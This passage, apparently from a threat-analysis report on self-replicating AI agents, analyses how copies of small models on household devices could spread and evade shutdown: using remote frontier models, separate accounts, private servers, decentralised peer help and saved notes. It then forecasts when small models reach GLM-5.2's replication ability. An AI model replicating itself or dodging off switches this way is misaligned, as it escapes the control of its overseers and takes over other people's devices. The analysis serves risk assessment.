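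Describing a problem well enough to get useful advice also makes the agent easier to find, because it has to explain what device it is on, what it is trying to install and what went wrong. One such request may look ordinary, but a long series about different strangers' devices looks much more unusual, and the provider has a record of all of them. A refusal could also come at the worst moment, after the agent has stopped an old process but before it has started the new one.

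If all the copies share one account, closing it cuts them all off at once. Separate accounts would remove that weakness, but each copy would have to open and pay for its own.

Only Anthropic and its partners can offer Claude Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 has open weights, so any company with enough hardware can host it and no single company can withdraw it from everyone. Each host still controls its own service and expects payment.

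### Running the large model privately

Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on their own server avoids the provider. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that attackers can now do this to produce phishing emails, fraud scripts and other malicious content. But another expert in the article said that few attackers yet have the skill to massively scale up their work with AI.

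The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the download. GLM-5.2's weights take up 372 GB at 4 bits, so a server needs at least five 80 GB cards to hold them, and eight would leave comfortable room for the cache. If each card rents for $3 an hour, eight cost about $17,300 a month. That would pay for about 60,000 of the $0.28 sessions from SiliconFlow, or 2,000 a day. trackr.live also concludes that running the model privately saves money only with steady, heavy use. A criminal might still pay extra to avoid a provider's records.

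A private server is also a central point that someone can shut down. The company renting it out can end the contract, the police can seize it, and its network provider can disconnect it.

A population of copies could avoid any central server by sending hard questions to the strongest machines it had already taken over, much as the worm built by Guan and colleagues shared its graphics cards. In homes, a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop might send its questions to a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC. Defenders would have no single machine to disconnect, but the larger model would still be small and often fail at the same tasks.

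### More ability in exchange for an off switch

A small agent can achieve more with help from a remote model, but the more it depends on that help, the more it loses the main advantage of running on household hardware, which is that there is no central off switch. Suppose each copy produces an average of 0.7 new copies in its lifetime without help and 1.4 with it. The population grows while the remote model is available. Once someone cuts off access, the existing copies keep running, but they produce too few new copies to replace themselves, so the population shrinks.

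Cutting off access to the remote model would stop new installations immediately if that model directed every step, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's test. If it answered only occasional questions, the copies would continue replicating at their unaided success rate.

The copies could also save the advice they receive. Anthropic's agents passed notes to later copies, and such notes could include a frontier model's solution for a particular brand of TV box. The agent might then not need to ask again when it reaches another box of that brand. A provider therefore prevents more spread by closing the account early than by waiting until the agent has collected answers for the most common devices.

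## Projecting when small models reach the required level

An agent needs less outside help as its model improves. Small models have improved quickly since 2023. In October 2026, Anthropic forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model to complete the company's replication test, by the end of the year.

### Progress at a fixed size

Epoch AI has collected scores for models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The longest record is for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The table shows the best score each year.

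| Year | About 8 billion parameters | About 30 billion | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% (Mistral 7B) | – | 42% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 30% (Llama 3 8B) | 56% (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 75% (o1) |
| 2025, to August | 63% (EXAONE Deep 7.8B) | 74% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 87% (Grok 4) |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the small model of 2023 showed no useful ability on this test. In 2025, a model of about the same size beat the best 30-billion-parameter model of 2024.

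The improvement continued into 2026. Hugging Face compares models that fit on an expensive laptop, using one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The best such model in May 2024 had 70 billion parameters and scored 10. Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, scored 46 with fewer than half as many parameters.

The same article calculates that the best score doubled every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. That doubling time would instead give 102, which is above the index's maximum of 100. Scores with a maximum can't keep doubling, so they are a poor basis for long projections.

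Scores on agent tests would be more relevant to replication, but few of these tests go back to 2023, when small models would have scored close to zero. Even so, agents have clearly improved. In 2023, agents built on GPT-4 completed only the easiest of Kinniment and colleagues' tasks, while in 2026 the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got a model running on eight types of hardware.

### Where the gains came from

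Distillation accounts for some of the largest jumps. The Chinese company DeepSeek took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained it on the outputs of R1, a much larger reasoning model. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for the version with the same number of parameters that Alibaba had released four months earlier. Part of the gain came from the distilled model reasoning at length before it answers, which takes more time on household hardware.

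Reinforcement learning also helped, though how much depends on the test. Alibaba used it to train QwQ-32B, which beat the preview released a few months earlier by only 3 points on GPQA Diamond but by 16 points on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index.

Better training data probably also matters a great deal, but its effect is harder to isolate because developers usually change the data and training method together. Tsinghua University credits data processing along with training algorithms and model architecture.

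Mixture-of-experts designs make large models fast enough to use on a laptop, which is why Hugging Face lists them first among its causes. But they don't seem to make a model of a given total size more capable. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 43 on the index, 3 points less than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

The forecast depends partly on whether these causes can keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. If small models improved recently mostly by learning to reason, and most of those gains have already been made, progress could slow toward the lower rate. There is no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

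### The densing law

In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University published the *densing law* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It concerns *capability density*, which they define as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

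The researchers trained a family of reference models of different sizes and fitted two curves to the results. The first predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers, from its size and the amount of text it trained on. The second is S-shaped and converts the loss into a benchmark score. Working backwards through both curves turns any other model's score into a number of effective parameters. The researchers then took the highest density achieved up to each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

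ln(highest density) = *A* × time + *B*

If density grows exponentially at rate *A*, its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *A*. "Densing Law of LLMs" found that density doubles about every three and a half months, so *A* is about 0.2 per month. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. An earlier draft of the paper put the doubling time at about three months, which would make the yearly fall about sixteenfold.

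Individual models have sometimes improved faster than the densing law predicts. In May 2025, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, almost as high as its 32-billion-parameter model from January. That is a fourfold reduction in size in four months, instead of the seven months predicted by the densing law.

The law has two weaknesses as a guide to replication. It is based on models that set records, and a model can set a record partly because its training data resembled the test, so the law could exaggerate some of the progress. It also describes base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a useful agent, so it could miss much of the progress that matters for replication.

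### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming card

Epoch AI measures the delay more directly and finds that models small enough to fit on a single top gaming card take 6 to 12 months to match the best model in the world, depending on the benchmark. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B came within a point of OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond about seven months after o1's release.

That estimate is from August 2025. The newer findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover open models of any size, most of which are too large for a household graphics card. But the 6-to-12-month range still looked about right in early 2026. Qwen3.5-27B, which Artificial Analysis found to match a version of GPT-5, came out less than nine months after GPT-5.

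The real delay may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so a small model can match an older model's scores without being as useful.

### Anthropic's forecast

Zhou and Freeman's forecast uses the ECI, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks. For each benchmark, a separate S-shaped curve relates a model's ECI to its expected score. ECI scores can therefore keep rising after models reach the top of an easy benchmark, which makes the scale better suited to long trends than any single test. According to Epoch AI, an 8-point difference is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

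爱范儿 reports that small models have gained 13.7 ECI points a year and that the researchers extended this line until it reached GLM-5.2's level. The calculation is

years to wait = (GLM-5.2's ECI − small models' ECI) ÷ 13.7

The forecast appeared on October 12, 80 days before the end of the year. At 13.7 points a year, small models would gain 3 points in that time, so the forecast implies that the trend line was about 3 points below GLM-5.2 in October.

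Because the gap is so small, the date doesn't depend much on the rate of progress. Small models would catch up in late January 2027 at 10 points a year, and in April at 6 points a year. Errors in the scores matter more, because each point moves the date by about 27 days. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans almost 7 points, or six months at 27 days a point. Scores for small models could be even less certain, since Epoch AI concentrates on frontier models and describes its coverage of small ones as "spottier".

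Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. That would be a rate of 24 points a year, well above the longer trend of 14. If small models have sped up as well, they would reach the required level earlier than Anthropic expected.

Other methods give a range of dates for a model of about 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2.

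| Method | Projected date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's ECI trend | End of 2026 |
| 6 to 12 months after closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, if that was in February 2026 | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| The same, if Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in November 2025 | May to November 2026 |
| Densing law, counting all 744 billion parameters | November 2027 |
| Densing law, treating GLM-5.2 as a dense model of about 170 billion | March 2027 |

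The February date comes from the four-month lag. The November date comes from Lambert, who considered GLM-5.2 the first open model to reach the standard that Claude Opus 4.5 had set for coding agents 204 days earlier. The last row uses the rule of thumb that a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters, here √(744 × 40). Both densing-law dates assume GLM-5.2 had a record density when it came out. If it didn't, small models would catch up sooner.

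Nolan reports Anthropic's view that the gap between models is closing. Small models are closing the gap with GLM-5.2, because its score is fixed. On these figures they aren't closing the gap with the best models, which gain 14 points a year while small models gain 13.7.

### Whether a small model has reached GLM-5.2's level

On one general index, the small model Qwen3.8-27B has nearly matched GLM-5.2. It scored 52, which Willison's comparison put one point behind GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) had given GLM-5.2 a score of 51 when it came out in June, but that score was evidently no longer the right one to use.

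A difference of one point is too small to mean much. By this index, Anthropic's forecast was about right and the densing-law dates were too late. However, the forecast was about the ECI, which combines different tests from this index.

A copy run on household hardware would do slightly worse. Hugging Face notes that Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision, and that a 4-bit copy usually scores 1 to 3 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B would then be about 2 to 4 points behind on a gaming PC.

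A small model that reached the required level might also take a long time to complete each task. GLM-5.2 generates an average of 43,000 tokens per task in the index, according to Artificial Analysis. If a small model needed as many tokens to do as well, an average task would take about 18 minutes on a gaming PC at 40 tokens per second and almost 31 hours on Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes.

The best check would be to give Qwen3.8-27B the eight-machine test that GLM-5.2 passed. The small models that failed it were not the strongest of their size. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, scored 31 on the same version of the index on which Qwen3.6-27B scored 46. So a 27-billion-parameter model might already have been able to pass in October.

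### From an index score to replication

The forecast assumes that a small model that matches GLM-5.2's score would also match its ability to replicate. Tests by Air and colleagues provide some evidence for this. The replication rate of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model rose from 0% to 13% in one generation. Chance could explain that rise, but not the larger rise in how often the model took control of its target.

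Larger models improved in the same way, though not smoothly.

| Release | Claude Opus | Release | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 6% | August 2025 | 0% |
| November 2025 | 16% | November 2025 | 0% |
| February 2026 | 81% | March 2026 | 33% |

Claude Opus went from 16% to 81% in three months, a period in which the frontier would normally gain about 3.5 ECI points. Success rates can jump like this when a task has several steps, because the chances of passing each step multiply. Air and colleagues divided the task into eight milestones. An agent that passes each one 80% of the time completes all eight about 17% of the time, while an agent that passes each one 97% of the time completes all eight about 78% of the time. Models can therefore seem unable to replicate for several generations and then succeed most of the time after a modest improvement.

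This steepness also makes a general index a poor guide to which model will succeed. The latest Claude and GPT models in the table came out a month apart, yet one succeeded more than twice as often as the other. A small model 3 points short of GLM-5.2, or even level with it, could have a very different success rate.

Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models in particular. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from hosting companies running the open models badly. The finding suggests that projections based on catching up with closed models, such as the second and third rows of the earlier table, are too early. It doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B's score is more inflated than GLM-5.2's,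 because GLM-5.2 is also an open model.

A more specific reason for doubt is that small models have improved far more at reasoning than at storing facts. A 27-billion-parameter model that matches GLM-5.2's score on an index therefore probably still contains much less information about obscure devices.

A newer model isn't always better at a particular task. In Hintze's test, Qwen3.6 27B wrote a program that trained working self-copying models, and Qwen3.8 27B failed to do so in five rounds. This is weak evidence of a decline, because each model had only one conversation. If both had a 50% chance of success, the older one would succeed and the newer one fail a quarter of the time.

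GLM-5.2's level may be the wrong target. It could be too high, because a somewhat weaker model might also pass Anthropic's test. It is probably too low for spread between real homes, because the test left every device open. Nobody has measured how quickly small models are getting better at finding and entering devices that are not open, so we can't use the 13.7-point trend to predict when they will be able to do so. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after" small models catch up, while 爱范儿 interprets the forecast as meaning within a year or two. The longer period seems the safer reading, although a small model could pass the simplified test at any time.
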